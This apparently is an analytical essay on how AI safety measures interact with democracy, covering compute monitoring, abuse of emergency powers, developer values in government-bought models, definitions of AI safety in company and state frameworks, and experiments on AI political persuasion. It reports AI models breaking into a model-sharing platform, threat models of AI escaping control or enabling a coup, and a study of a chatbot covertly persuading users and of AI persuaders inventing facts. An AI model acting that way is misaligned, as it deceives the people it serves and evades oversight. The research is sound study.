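Monitoring computing power is a much milder proposal. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips, which a government can count and inspect, much as it does with uranium. The blogger thedavidsj, who has been a leading adviser to the US government on chip export controls, rejects that comparison in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*. Inspectors can make sure that uranium goes to power stations without watching anyone who uses the electricity. AI chips have many legitimate uses, so identifying the dangerous ones means looking at what people compute. thedavidsj spent months looking for a way to detect only the risky uses and concluded that there probably isn't one.

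Some supporters of monitoring have raised similar concerns. Howard quotes the policy researcher Yo Shavit, who warned that exhaustive enforcement through chips would require "surveilling and policing individual citizens' use of their personal computers" and considered this unacceptable. Researchers who proposed worldwide monitoring in 2024 warned that it could "entrench authoritarian regimes", according to a 2025 article in the magazine New Humanist.

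How intrusive monitoring becomes depends on its purpose. Inspectors need to watch a small number of very large data centres to find out who is building the world's most capable system, but to keep a particular ability out of everyone's hands, they have to watch more computers as that ability gets cheaper to develop. Suppose, for illustration, that training a dangerous system costs $100 million and the cost falls tenfold each year. After three years it would cost $100,000, which many small businesses could afford. MIRI's proposed ban on superintelligence could require this kind of expanding surveillance unless governments also restricted the research that lowers the cost, which would mean controlling what scientists publish.

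"Draconian measures" accepts some export controls and rules requiring suppliers to check their customers, but argues that a harsh regime would probably create more risk than it removed. Suppose that controls create a 3% chance of permanent dictatorship, and that this is as bad as an AI catastrophe. If they cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 4%, they are worth having, because the total risk falls to 7%. If they cut it only to 8%, the total risk rises to 11%. Somebody who starts from MIRI's 90% estimate of catastrophe could reasonably accept a much larger risk of dictatorship, which is one reason the two sides consider each other reckless.

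### Powers that outlast their purpose

Governments also stretch powers beyond their original purpose. After the attacks of 2001, the Patriot Act let American investigators collect records "relevant" to an investigation. As Patel recounts, the National Security Agency used this to justify collecting practically every phone record in the country for years, with a secret court's approval.

Patel's more recent example is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for keeping factories running during the Korean War. It also declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, using a power that Congress had created to keep Huawei components out of military hardware. Patel thinks the Pentagon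 could reasonably have declined to buy from a supplier that might cut it off, but he objects to it trying to punish Anthropic for refusing its terms.

Patel expects officials to abuse laws written for AI even more easily, because terms like "mass persuasion risk" and "autonomy risk" are vague. If a chatbot told users that the president's tariffs were a mistake, officials could call it manipulative. If it refused to help with surveillance, they could call it dangerously autonomous. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants AI safety to cover harmful manipulation, because a regulator can't decide whether AI has distorted people's political beliefs without some view of what those people should believe.

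A law can avoid much of this by regulating conduct instead of opinions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe how Taiwan responded in 2024 to advertisements that impersonated public figures. The government convened 447 randomly selected citizens in 44 online rooms. They recommended labels for unsigned advertisements, liability for platforms that carried unsolicited deepfakes, and slower connections for services that didn't comply. Parliament passed the law with support from several parties, and impersonation advertisements fell by 94% within a year. However, impersonation is easier to regulate than misleading political argument because almost nobody defends it.

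Safety measures that overreach are sometimes reversed. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions. A 1995 bill would have outlawed publishing bomb-making instructions online, but Congress narrowed it to people who knowingly helped a crime. Kapoor and Narayanan, who recount both episodes, add that terrorism with dynamite led to a lasting expansion of FBI surveillance. The first two cases suggest that working courts and legislatures can correct a bad safety law, so such laws are most dangerous where democracy is already weak. New Humanist points out that the EU's AI Act, which elected representatives approved, requires periodic reviews but has no firm expiry date that would force lawmakers to reconsider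 it.

### Whose values a government buys

Critics on the left worry that "safety" turns political choices into technical ones. Brian Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, compares AI safety to President Truman's promise of a "right to safety" for Black Americans facing mob violence. The political scientist Naomi Murakawa argues that Truman's promise directed reform towards modernising the police and away from questioning state violence. Chen fears that audits and standards will likewise replace arguments about surveillance and workers' power. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, asks "safety for whom?" and argues that phrases like "catastrophic risk" can shut down debate.

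Delegating decisions to experts can be compatible with democracy. Legislatures let specialists decide which drugs are safe, and can change the law if they dislike the results. Delegation is harder to defend when the experts work for a company and the public has no say over their instructions.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think this is already happening when governments buy AI. Developers write a constitution or specification for each model, setting out what the model should refuse, what advice it may give and which views it should treat as legitimate. A government that buys the model also gets these judgements. This influence is harder to notice than a threat to cut off supplies, because a ministry knows when it has lost access to a payment network but may not notice how its model frames a question.

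Suppose a ministry uses a foreign model to draft guidance on care for elderly people. The model is honest, follows its specification and tends to present care by relatives as a burden that the state should relieve. Many voters see such care as a family duty. Officials can edit each draft, but they are busy and the drafts read well. After a few years the guidance has moved towards the developer's view, although no minister chose this and voters had no chance to reject it. The same can happen in the developer's own country. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues stress that this shift results from "alignment working as intended", so a better-aligned model would not solve the problem.

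They don't claim that one fixed ideology is spreading everywhere. Governments can customise models, and developers revise their rules under political and commercial pressure. A model's defaults matter most where a government lacks the staff or authority to change them. Open-weight models help, since a group of countries could adapt one and share it. But those countries would still depend on a few chip suppliers and would have to agree on whose values to use. Government buyers also tend to prefer products that come with support and guarantees.

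Moving authority away from elected officials is not always bad for democracy. Anthropic's refusal limited what an elected government could do, and people who fear mass surveillance may welcome that. Courts also limit governments, but they have constitutional authority to do so and judges have to explain their decisions in public, whereas a company can change its mind for commercial reasons.

### Letting the public write the rules

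One remedy is to let the public draft the rules. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite experiments in which representative groups of citizens discussed and wrote a constitution for a model. These models did about as well on safety tests as models with developer-written rules, and showed less bias. The researchers recommend that different societies write different constitutions, and that regulators either adopt the recommendations of standing citizens' assemblies or publicly explain why not.

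In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley doubts that people who call for democratic models would like the results. More Americans have a positive than a negative opinion of Jefferson Davis, who led the slaveholding Confederacy, although Masley notes that some may confuse him with Thomas Jefferson. A model that represented the median American would also be unsure about evolution. This is a good objection to copying opinion polls into a model, but a weaker one to using citizens' panels, whose members hear evidence and each other's reasons before they decide.

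Companies may also be unwilling to share power with people they disagree with. Masley quotes Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, on a nine-member outside ethics board that took two years to set up at Google. It collapsed within about a week because critics objected to a conservative member. The political scientist Henry Farrell argues in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* that many people in AI would prefer a democracy without the politics. Citizens' panels are open to this criticism if they only advise, because a company can ignore the participants and they can't vote it out.

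Patel prefers Amodei's idea that companies should offer models with different constitutions and let users choose among them. This works for someone choosing a chatbot, but not for someone whose benefits depend on a model that a ministry chose.

### Dickens's plan for sharing superintelligence

"Democratising AI" can mean giving many people access to AI or giving the public control over it. Dickens prefers the first in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* (2026), because a single superintelligence that did whatever voters wanted could force everyone to live as the majority chose. Masley gives the example of a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, where the Muslims might never get permission for a mosque if residents voted on every new building. Bostrom similarly expects that after terrorists had destroyed a few cities, a frightened public would strongly support locking up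 a hundred innocent people for every real plotter if that would prevent another attack.

Dickens would introduce superintelligence gradually:

1. Give everyone a personal AI assistant that is capable but not superintelligent.
2. Develop a slightly better AI, too weak to defeat all the existing assistants together.
3. Give everyone the better AI, then repeat steps 2 and 3.

A developer that kept the new AI for itself would risk a conflict with the rest of the world, and would lose. A rough calculation shows how small the AI's improvements might have to be for this to hold. Suppose a side's strength is its share of the world's computing power multiplied by the quality of its AI. A developer with 5% of the computing power would need AI 19 times as good as everyone else's to match the rest of the world combined. With 30%, it would need AI only 2.3 times as good. If the assistants ran in the developer's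 own data centres, it could also switch them off. So other people would need to control much of the hardware as well as having the software.

Dickens gives the plan a 1–10% chance of solving even the problem of a developer who refuses to share, and doubts that it would help if attacking is easier than defending. One reader suggested checking for especially destructive abilities before each release and delaying the release until countermeasures were ready. The plan also needs an international agreement to keep progress slow, monitoring of chips, and something like a remote kill switch on every data centre. The critics worry about much the same central powers. Dickens recognises this, sees the plan only as a fallback, and would rather pause frontier development by treaty.

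Personal liberty and majority rule are both necessary here. If everyone has a powerful AI and nobody can make collective decisions, one person can impose a deadly risk on everyone else. Despite these doubts about majorities, Dickens wishes people could vote on whether companies may build unsafe superintelligence.

### Measures that serve both aims, and measures that don't

Good design can reduce the conflict. A body with the power to stop a dangerous training run doesn't need authority over what models tell their users. Several institutions could share the power to stop a run, a court could review each order quickly, and the power could expire unless the legislature renewed it. Outside auditors can look for misaligned goals and for secret loyalties to a company or a president, as long as neither chooses the auditors. Published rules for a model's behavior let people see what the developer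 intended, but only testing shows whether the model follows them.

These measures serve both safety and democracy:

- Incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and legal protection for outside researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect these to help however AI develops.
- Independent audits and published model rules, with the limits just described.
- Lasting records of decisions that public bodies make with AI, so that courts and citizens can challenge them.
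- Contracts that let public bodies switch between AI suppliers, which limits the influence of any one developer's values or errors.
- Stronger defences at likely targets, such as screening of DNA orders and better security for hospitals and power grids.
- Expiry dates and court review for emergency powers over AI.

Other measures help with one aim at some cost to the other:

| Measure | Main benefit | Main cost |
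|---|---|---|
| Releasing model weights | Makes people less dependent on a few companies | Arms attackers, and nobody can reverse it |
| Licensing frontier developers | Keeps out careless developers | Leaves fewer companies in control, and officials can threaten to withdraw a licence |
| Letting a government block releases | Gives defenders time to prepare | Officials could block models whose answers they dislike |
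| Monitoring chips beyond the largest data centres | Makes secret projects harder to hide | Exposes ordinary users to surveillance |
| Banning "manipulative" AI in broad terms | Covers new kinds of deception | Lets officials punish opinions |
| Having several competing regulators | Makes it harder for one group to capture oversight | May make a superintelligence harder to control |
| Merging frontier work into one national project | Could reduce racing between companies | Gives a few leaders the means for a coup |

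## Whether harm to democracy counts as a safety harm

Some definitions of AI safety cover harm to democracy, and others leave it out. Under the first kind, a licensing board with the power to censor chatbots would itself be a safety problem. Weighing safety against democracy assumes that the two are separate, which is not true under those definitions.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that how a field is defined affects what its researchers read, whom they work with and whom politicians treat as experts. For example, a government that thinks of AI safety as a branch of engineering is unlikely to invite a specialist in electoral fraud to its safety summit.

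Three cases help to compare the definitions:

- **The robocall.** This is the 2024 call to New Hampshire voters in a synthetic copy of Joe Biden's voice.
- **The rigged electoral roll.** In this invented case, an election office uses AI to find out-of-date entries on the roll. Officials loyal to the governing party set it to be much stricter in districts that vote for the opposition, and it strikes off 40,000 people who are entitled to vote.
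- **The coup.** A head of government and a few allies use obedient AI to take control of the state, and no later election can remove them.

In all three, the AI does what its operators want.

### Harm as the test

Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose that research belongs to AI safety if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". They name distortions of the democratic process and private concentration of power among the topics that clearly qualify. In their view, many safety researchers would accept this rule if asked, but often treat such topics as marginal.

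The rule does not make all election security work part of AI safety. Research on detecting cloned voices in calls to voters counts, and so does auditing the software that removes names from voter rolls. But if clerks carried out the same purge with a spreadsheet, a lawyer's work to fight it would not count, even though the voters would lose just as much.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the rule against two narrower ones. One limits AI safety to catastrophic harm from future systems. The other treats it as a branch of safety engineering, so research counts only if it uses that discipline's methods, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are. They judge each of the three rules by whether it explains what existing safety research has in common and whether it would help reduce harm.

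The catastrophe-only rule fits existing research poorly. Most technical safety work consists of experiments on today's models, and its methods seldom depend on how large the harm is. A model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. Under this rule, two researchers could run similar experiments, and only the one who added a passage about future superintelligence would count as doing AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also note that one recognised catastrophe, in which AI undermines democracy so badly that people permanently lose political power, is a "scaled up" version of something that researchers on social harms already study.

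The engineering rule would exclude some of the field's founding work, including philosophical arguments about whether intelligent machines would seek power. It would also exclude licensing proposals.

To show that their rule would reduce more harm, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first ranks every project by how much harm it is expected to prevent. The second does the same but first rules out projects that don't concern catastrophes, and the third first rules out projects that don't use engineering methods. The first community should do best, since it can still choose any project that the others would choose.

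This would be decisive if ranking projects took no effort and people did it well. But researchers also follow fashion, and referees tend to favour work like their own. If nine-tenths of an enlarged field studied present-day harms, its conferences might favour work on those harms regardless of merit. In response to a similar worry, Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that work on catastrophes would still come first if it deserved to, but not automatically. They add that they suspect it doesn't deserve to. People who hold the narrow view will probably take that remark as a sign that their work would lose funding in a broader field.

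It is also unclear whether losing democracy is a harm at all. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that their rule does not cover every moral question about AI. They write that questions of power and legitimacy "are not naturally posed in the language of harm reduction". The rule also excludes research on using technology to create new forms of political representation, because that research tries to improve things rather than prevent harm.

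Suppose the coup's leaders are generous. Nobody dies, incomes rise, and the courts settle divorces and debts as fairly as before. People have still lost their say in who governs them, which looks like a matter of legitimacy. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would probably answer that this loss is a harm in itself, since they count distortions of the democratic process as harms. But that answer would bring back much of what they excluded from the field. Their rule is clear about the robocall, because it deceived people, but least clear about the coup, where the stakes are highest.

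### What safety meant before AI

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) starts from safety science, the discipline behind technical standards for cars and industrial machinery. In that field, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Some risk nearly always remains, so people have to judge how much is acceptable for a given use.

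By this standard, the robocall was no more a safety failure than a misleading leaflet, and the purge of the voter roll is not one either. The coup counts only for the deaths, injuries and destruction it causes, so a coup that caused none would not be a safety failure.

The meaning has since widened. Fearnley and Habli borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that words for harm tend to spread to milder cases and to new kinds of case. In the 1970s "bullying" meant repeated, deliberate aggression by children against weaker children. It now includes adults who shun a colleague at work. "AI safety" has spread in the same way, to milder harms such as chatbots leaving people anxious or low, and to new kinds of harm such as systemic injustice and existential risk. Fearnley and Habli list the erosion of democratic processes as a systemic injustice.

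On this account, extending AI safety to democracy and limiting it to superintelligence are both new uses of the word "safety". This weakens any defence of the narrow view that says the word had a settled meaning until others stretched it. The defence still has some force, because human extinction is plainly harm to human health, and so is closer to the old meaning than a purged electoral roll is. Fearnley and Habli count existential risk as new partly because it is speculative and long-term, and partly because it includes people losing their agency without dying. But anyone who counts losing agency to a machine as a safety harm needs a reason not to count losing it to a president.

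Fearnley and Habli attribute the widening mostly to the technology. The control system of a nuclear power station had a limited job and could not write propaganda. They describe benefits and drawbacks of the change but don't say whether it is good overall.

One benefit of defining safety broadly is that people who look for a wider range of harms are more likely to see how those harms interact. Another is that it makes safety cases more specific. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The British nuclear industry began writing them more than 60 years ago. When safety can mean many things, the writer has to specify which harms the case covers, how much risk is left and for whom. For a system that deletes names from the electoral roll, the election office would have to state how many wrongful deletions it considers acceptable,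 and whether the figure is the same in every district. If officials had to publish this, they would find it harder to hide what they were doing.

The drawbacks of a broad definition of safety include overload and vagueness. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". Yudkowsky's objection to sharing one name is similar. Fearnley and Habli also report growing disputes within the field and a risk of "safetywashing", in which companies present general improvements to a model as progress on safety. They think preventing AI from eroding democratic norms may belong to both safety and political governance, but that some division is worth keeping so that people know who is responsible for what.

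*Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns, Stoneham and seven others, 2025) proposes a compromise that would add psychological harm to the traditional list but keep systemic harm out, because systemic harm presents "intractable practical challenges for current safety methodologies". This methodological reason has some force, since nobody can repeat an election the way an engineer can repeat a brake test. But nobody can run a trial takeover by a superintelligence either, so the same reason would exclude much of what the narrow view includes. It also doesn't apply to every part of a systemic harm. For example, anyone with access to the roll software could measure its error rate in each district in an afternoon.

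| What counts as AI safety | Robocall | Rigged roll | Coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing any harm from AI | Yes | Yes | Yes, if losing a say in government is a harm |
| Preventing catastrophes | No | No, unless it makes every later election meaningless | Yes, if it lasts |
| Safety engineering | Detecting cloned voices | Measuring wrongful deletions | Auditing models for hidden loyalties |
| Protecting health, property and the environment | No | No | Only deaths, injuries and destruction |
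| The same, plus psychological harm | Only if the calls distress people | Only if losing the vote distresses people | Also fear and distress |

The definition in the engineering row classifies work by its methods, so it doesn't determine which harms count as safety harms. If an engineer who audits models and a constitutional lawyer both worked to prevent the same coup, only the engineer would be doing AI safety under this definition.

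Of the three cases, a violent coup that lasts comes closest to counting as a safety harm by everyone's definition. The rigged voter roll is much less likely to count, although it most resembles democratic backsliding. Backsliding can happen in many small steps, and a definition that requires a catastrophe may not apply until the last one, when there is no longer an independent court to hear a challenge.

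### What AI companies count

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. The first version, most of which dates from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of its risk categories. A model would have reached the top level, "Critical", if it could produce content "strong enough to convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their own interests.

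In April 2025 OpenAI removed the category. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. To qualify, a risk has to pass five tests:

1. There is a plausible route from the capability to severe harm.
2. Somebody can measure the capability.
3. The harm is severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions.
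4. The harm is new, in that nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
5. The harm is immediate, or nobody can undo it.

OpenAI said it dropped persuasion because persuasion did not fit these criteria, in particular the definition of severe harm. The company added that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the other ways OpenAI would deal with persuasion: the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave; restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying; and investigations of people who misuse them.

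Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the new framework's clearer categories while others were worried. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected specifically to the removal of persuasion. He agreed that society has to do part of the work but denied that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. He also entered the company's argument into o3, one of its own models. The response described the argument as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and included a recommendation to bring persuasion back, at least as a subject for research.

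The model's point about coherence has merit, because the third test almost settles the question by itself. It counts only deaths, injuries and economic damage, so a stolen election can't pass unless many people die or the economy collapses. The coup passes the fifth test as well as any cyberattack does, since nobody can remove the new rulers, and it passes the fourth if five people can now do what used to take five hundred. But if the coup is bloodless, it fails the third. OpenAI explains that it set a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. That is a good reason for a high bar, but it doesn't explain why only deaths, injuries and economic damage count towards it.

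OpenAI has since brought election interference back in another document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations under Californian and European rules. The framework lists four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The last includes "influence operations, election interference", and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or "undermine democratic processes".

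OpenAI has set out tiers of danger for the other three risks, with examples of what a model at each tier could do. It has no tiers for manipulation, where it says its approach "remains exploratory", so no result in a manipulation test would by itself move a model into a more dangerous tier. The company considers monitoring after release a better defence against manipulation than testing before it. That may well be right about the robocall, since a test can show that a model is able to imitate a politician but not who will use it or how many people they will call.

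OpenAI keeps both documents and describes the Preparedness Framework as its own approach to the most serious risks. So the return of election interference is better evidence of what regulators ask for than of a change of mind at the company.

The Preparedness Framework is due to change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI no longer thought the framework suited the systems it was building. OpenAI's post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, describes the two events behind this, neither of which involved elections. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an upcoming model called Astra seemed to be reaching the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it confirmed in *Path to Astra*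 that Astra had reached that level.

OpenAI now addresses persuasion through its Model Spec, which also has a new version. The Spec's highest principles, which OpenAI calls red lines, already included a promise not to let its models be used for large-scale manipulation or to erode civic participation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found these red lines unchanged. The new version lists "third-party manipulation" as a source of risk, but this refers to outsiders who feed instructions to a model, not to anyone who deceives voters. The red lines are a serious commitment about how models behave, but unlike a tracked category, they don't oblige OpenAI to measure what a model can do and hold it back if the results are alarming.

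Other companies with much the same technology and evidence have drawn the boundary elsewhere. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. The framework covers models that someone could use to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for help with weapons and for AI that does AI research, but not for election interference, which the company dealt with through its rules for users.

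### What laws and governments count

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A frontier model must contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

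The robocall and voter roll cases fall outside this definition because the law does not count stealing an election as theft. Most of the coup also falls outside it, because the plotters supervise their AI, the AI never escapes their control, and a takeover may consist of many incidents, none of which kills 50 people.

The EU's AI Act covers more. It prohibits AI that uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness", among other kinds of manipulation, when this is likely to cause harm. It also classes as high-risk any AI intended to influence the outcome of an election or the way people vote. That could apply to a system built for political robocalls. Read literally, it could also apply to the roll software, if its operators intend it to help one party win. High-risk systems are still legal, but the people responsible for them have to manage the risks, keep records and allow for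 human oversight. These duties do little good if the human overseer is the one rigging the election. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't cover military robots that obey the president instead of the constitution.

Companies can sign a separate Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act's rules for the most capable models. The Code names the same four risks as OpenAI's governance framework. It defines harmful manipulation as distorting beliefs or behaviour across large populations or among important decision-makers, and mentions damage to democratic processes as a possible result. Deleting names from the voter roll doesn't fit this definition, because it doesn't require changing voters' minds. The Code includes concentration of power only as an example of other risks that companies should consider. This is about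 as close as any of these rules comes to covering the coup.

An early description of the UK AI Safety Institute's work, quoted by Fearnley and Habli, listed a system's "influence on democracy" among the properties the institute would examine. In February 2025 the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government's examples of what it would focus on included weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, but not elections. Yet the minister responsible, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work would not change, and spoke of protecting people from those who would use AI against the country's institutions and democratic values.

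"Security" in this sense can include election interference by a foreign power. It is much harder to include interference by a country's own government, because a security institute works for that government and is badly placed to name it as the threat. This difficulty applies to both the roll and the coup, which are crimes by people in office.

American usage has changed too. Chen recounts that in November 2023 Vice-President Kamala Harris defined AI risk to include threats "to our institutions" as well as to humanity as a whole. In 2025, under a new administration, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

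The 2026 International AI Safety Report sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts influence and manipulation under malicious use, which includes the robocall, and discusses effects on the labour market and people's autonomy under systemic risks. It has no chapter on rigged elections or seizures of power, although Bengio, who chairs the report, has called concentration of power a catastrophic risk in his own writing. Some of the governments with advisers on the report would presumably dislike a chapter on how governments use AI to stay in office.

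### What a panel of experts chose

The details of *Governing rapid technological change* suggest, if anything, that experts do not count concentration of power as a safety issue, even though 55% of respondents to the European survey were especially concerned about it.

The survey came out in December 2025, but its first round took place in April and May 2024. The researchers invited 203 people and 22 replied, mostly academics, policymakers and staff of think tanks and campaign groups. Each could choose up to three risks to democratic societies from a list of eight. Twelve chose "concentration of power to AI companies", ten chose disinformation, and five chose the safety and security of advanced AI systems.

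The option refers to companies, so the result is little evidence of how worried the panel was about governments or coups. The questionnaire's designers also listed concentration of power and the safety of advanced AI as separate answers, so respondents could not indicate by ticking a box that they considered concentrated power a safety problem.

Some did so in their comments, or came close. One thought that "the safety perspective on its own is insufficient" and that concentrations of power were the major risk. Another found talk of safety partly reductive but valued it as a framework that could make international cooperation possible. The second comment gives a practical reason to be careful with the word "safety", since rival governments may be able to agree on safety if it means preventing engineered plagues, but would be less likely to if it also meant fair elections.

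### Why the lists cannot decide the question

Manipulation of voters appears fairly often in these documents, but rigging by officials and seizures of power almost never do. If official practice fixed the meaning of AI safety, voter manipulation would be a safety harm in the EU and an open research problem at OpenAI, and would have no particular status in California.

One reason to distrust such a verdict is that the bodies that write the lists are also the most likely to cause the harm. Only a government can purge an electoral roll from within, and a coup would come through a government or a leading AI company. This could affect the lists even if everyone acted in good faith, because people who work in an institution tend to think of threats as coming from outside it.

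A law or company policy may also omit a harm for practical reasons. A legislature needs terms that a court can apply, and 50 deaths are easier to prove than damage to public debate. A legislator who believes that manipulation is among the worst things AI can do might still leave persuasion out of a safety law, for fear of how officials could use a vague ban on manipulative AI. A company deciding whether to release a model needs something it can measure before the decision is due. These are sensible reasons to leave a harm off a particular list, but they don't show that it isn't a safety harm. Nor does including a harm show that it is one, since a company may list election interference because a regulator told it to.

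Even if the lists agreed perfectly, they would only show how people use the words. In the 1970s everyone might have agreed that shunning a colleague wasn't bullying, but that wouldn't have made the colleague any less miserable. To argue about what AI safety ought to include, people have to say what they want the category for, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini do. Different purposes can justify different boundaries. A law that can stop a company from releasing a product should probably be narrow and exact. A research conference loses little by accepting a paper on electoral rolls, and attendees might learn something from it about how to audit software whose operators don't want it audited.

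For research, the case for counting harm to democracy as a safety harm is fairly good, at least where an AI system plays a real part in it. The case is strongest for the coup, which can be as large and permanent as the accepted catastrophes and which researchers would study with many of the same tools. It is weaker for the robocall, and depends on accepting that AI safety includes small harms as well as enormous ones.

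However, a problem that counts as part of AI safety isn't automatically entitled to the field's funding. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's own rule, a project to trace robocalls must compete with every other project on how much harm it would prevent. That depends heavily on how much robocalls and similar tactics have damaged elections so far.

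## How far AI has changed elections and political opinion

According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), the 2024 US presidential election was supposed to be the "first AI election". Experts warned that AI could flood voters with deepfakes (realistic fake recordings of people) and fabricated evidence of fraud. People repeated much the same warning before the November 2026 midterm elections.

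People who think the threat is growing and people who think it is overstated can both cite good experiments. AI that argues openly with someone changes minds better than any human persuaders researchers have compared it with, but it hardly changes them when it slips its arguments into everyday conversations. Nobody has shown that AI decided a national election.

### Experiments on open persuasion

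Researchers usually test AI persuasion by asking people for an opinion, having them chat with a model instructed to change it, and then asking again. A control group chats about something else, and researchers measure the effect as the difference between the groups.

In a 2025 *Nature* article, Lin and colleagues tested whether talking to an AI changes voters' views of candidates. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that in the American trials a chat of about six minutes moved support for a candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. The AI was particularly effective with a candidate's opponents, for example in raising Trump supporters' ratings of Kamala Harris. A four-point shift on this scale doesn't mean that 4% of the vote changed, because a Trump supporter whose rating of Harris rises from 10 to 14 would probably still vote for Trump.

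AI's value to a campaign depends on how it compares with other ways of persuading people. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, asked whether chatbots could persuade large numbers of voters more cheaply than ordinary campaigning. A voter has to receive a message before accepting it, so they considered the two steps separately. AI now does well at the second step. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

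AI may be better at weakening political opinions than at strengthening them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes conversations about housing, immigration and economic policy in which the AI tried to shift people's views in one direction or the other. It made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that it could make them more confident. A party might therefore find AI more useful for discouraging a rival's supporters from voting than for motivating its own, although the experiment measured confidence and not turnout.

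The hardest test of AI's persuasiveness was against debaters and professional canvassers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policies they would argue for, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. Online participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat on a non-political subject did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI also beat the canvassers, who came from a fundraising firm, by 5.9 points.

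Hackenburg and colleagues then used the AI to coach the debaters it had beaten, but this did not significantly improve their results. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared only when it had to write messages as short as theirs and take about a minute and a half over each. Under those limits it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were almost unable to tell when a persuader was making things up. A dishonest campaign would therefore lose little by letting its chatbot invent facts, unless somebody outside the conversation checked them.

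The researchers also tested behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and asking them to donate some of it to Save the Children. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. People were giving up real money, so they were doing more than agreeing politely. But the donations were small and came minutes after the conversation, and nobody had argued against the charity.

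### A chatbot that argues in secret

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or sinus treatments. A company trying to influence opinion would presumably be more discreet. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how much covert persuasion by AI changes people's political views.

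Researchers built a chatbot and gave it to 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who had four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation gave it a natural opening. The other participants kept an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of them had a single conversation in which an AI argued openly against their view.

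Eight weeks of hidden argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary). The single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. If the policy had been on a ballot, these effects would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point effect may be zero, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7.

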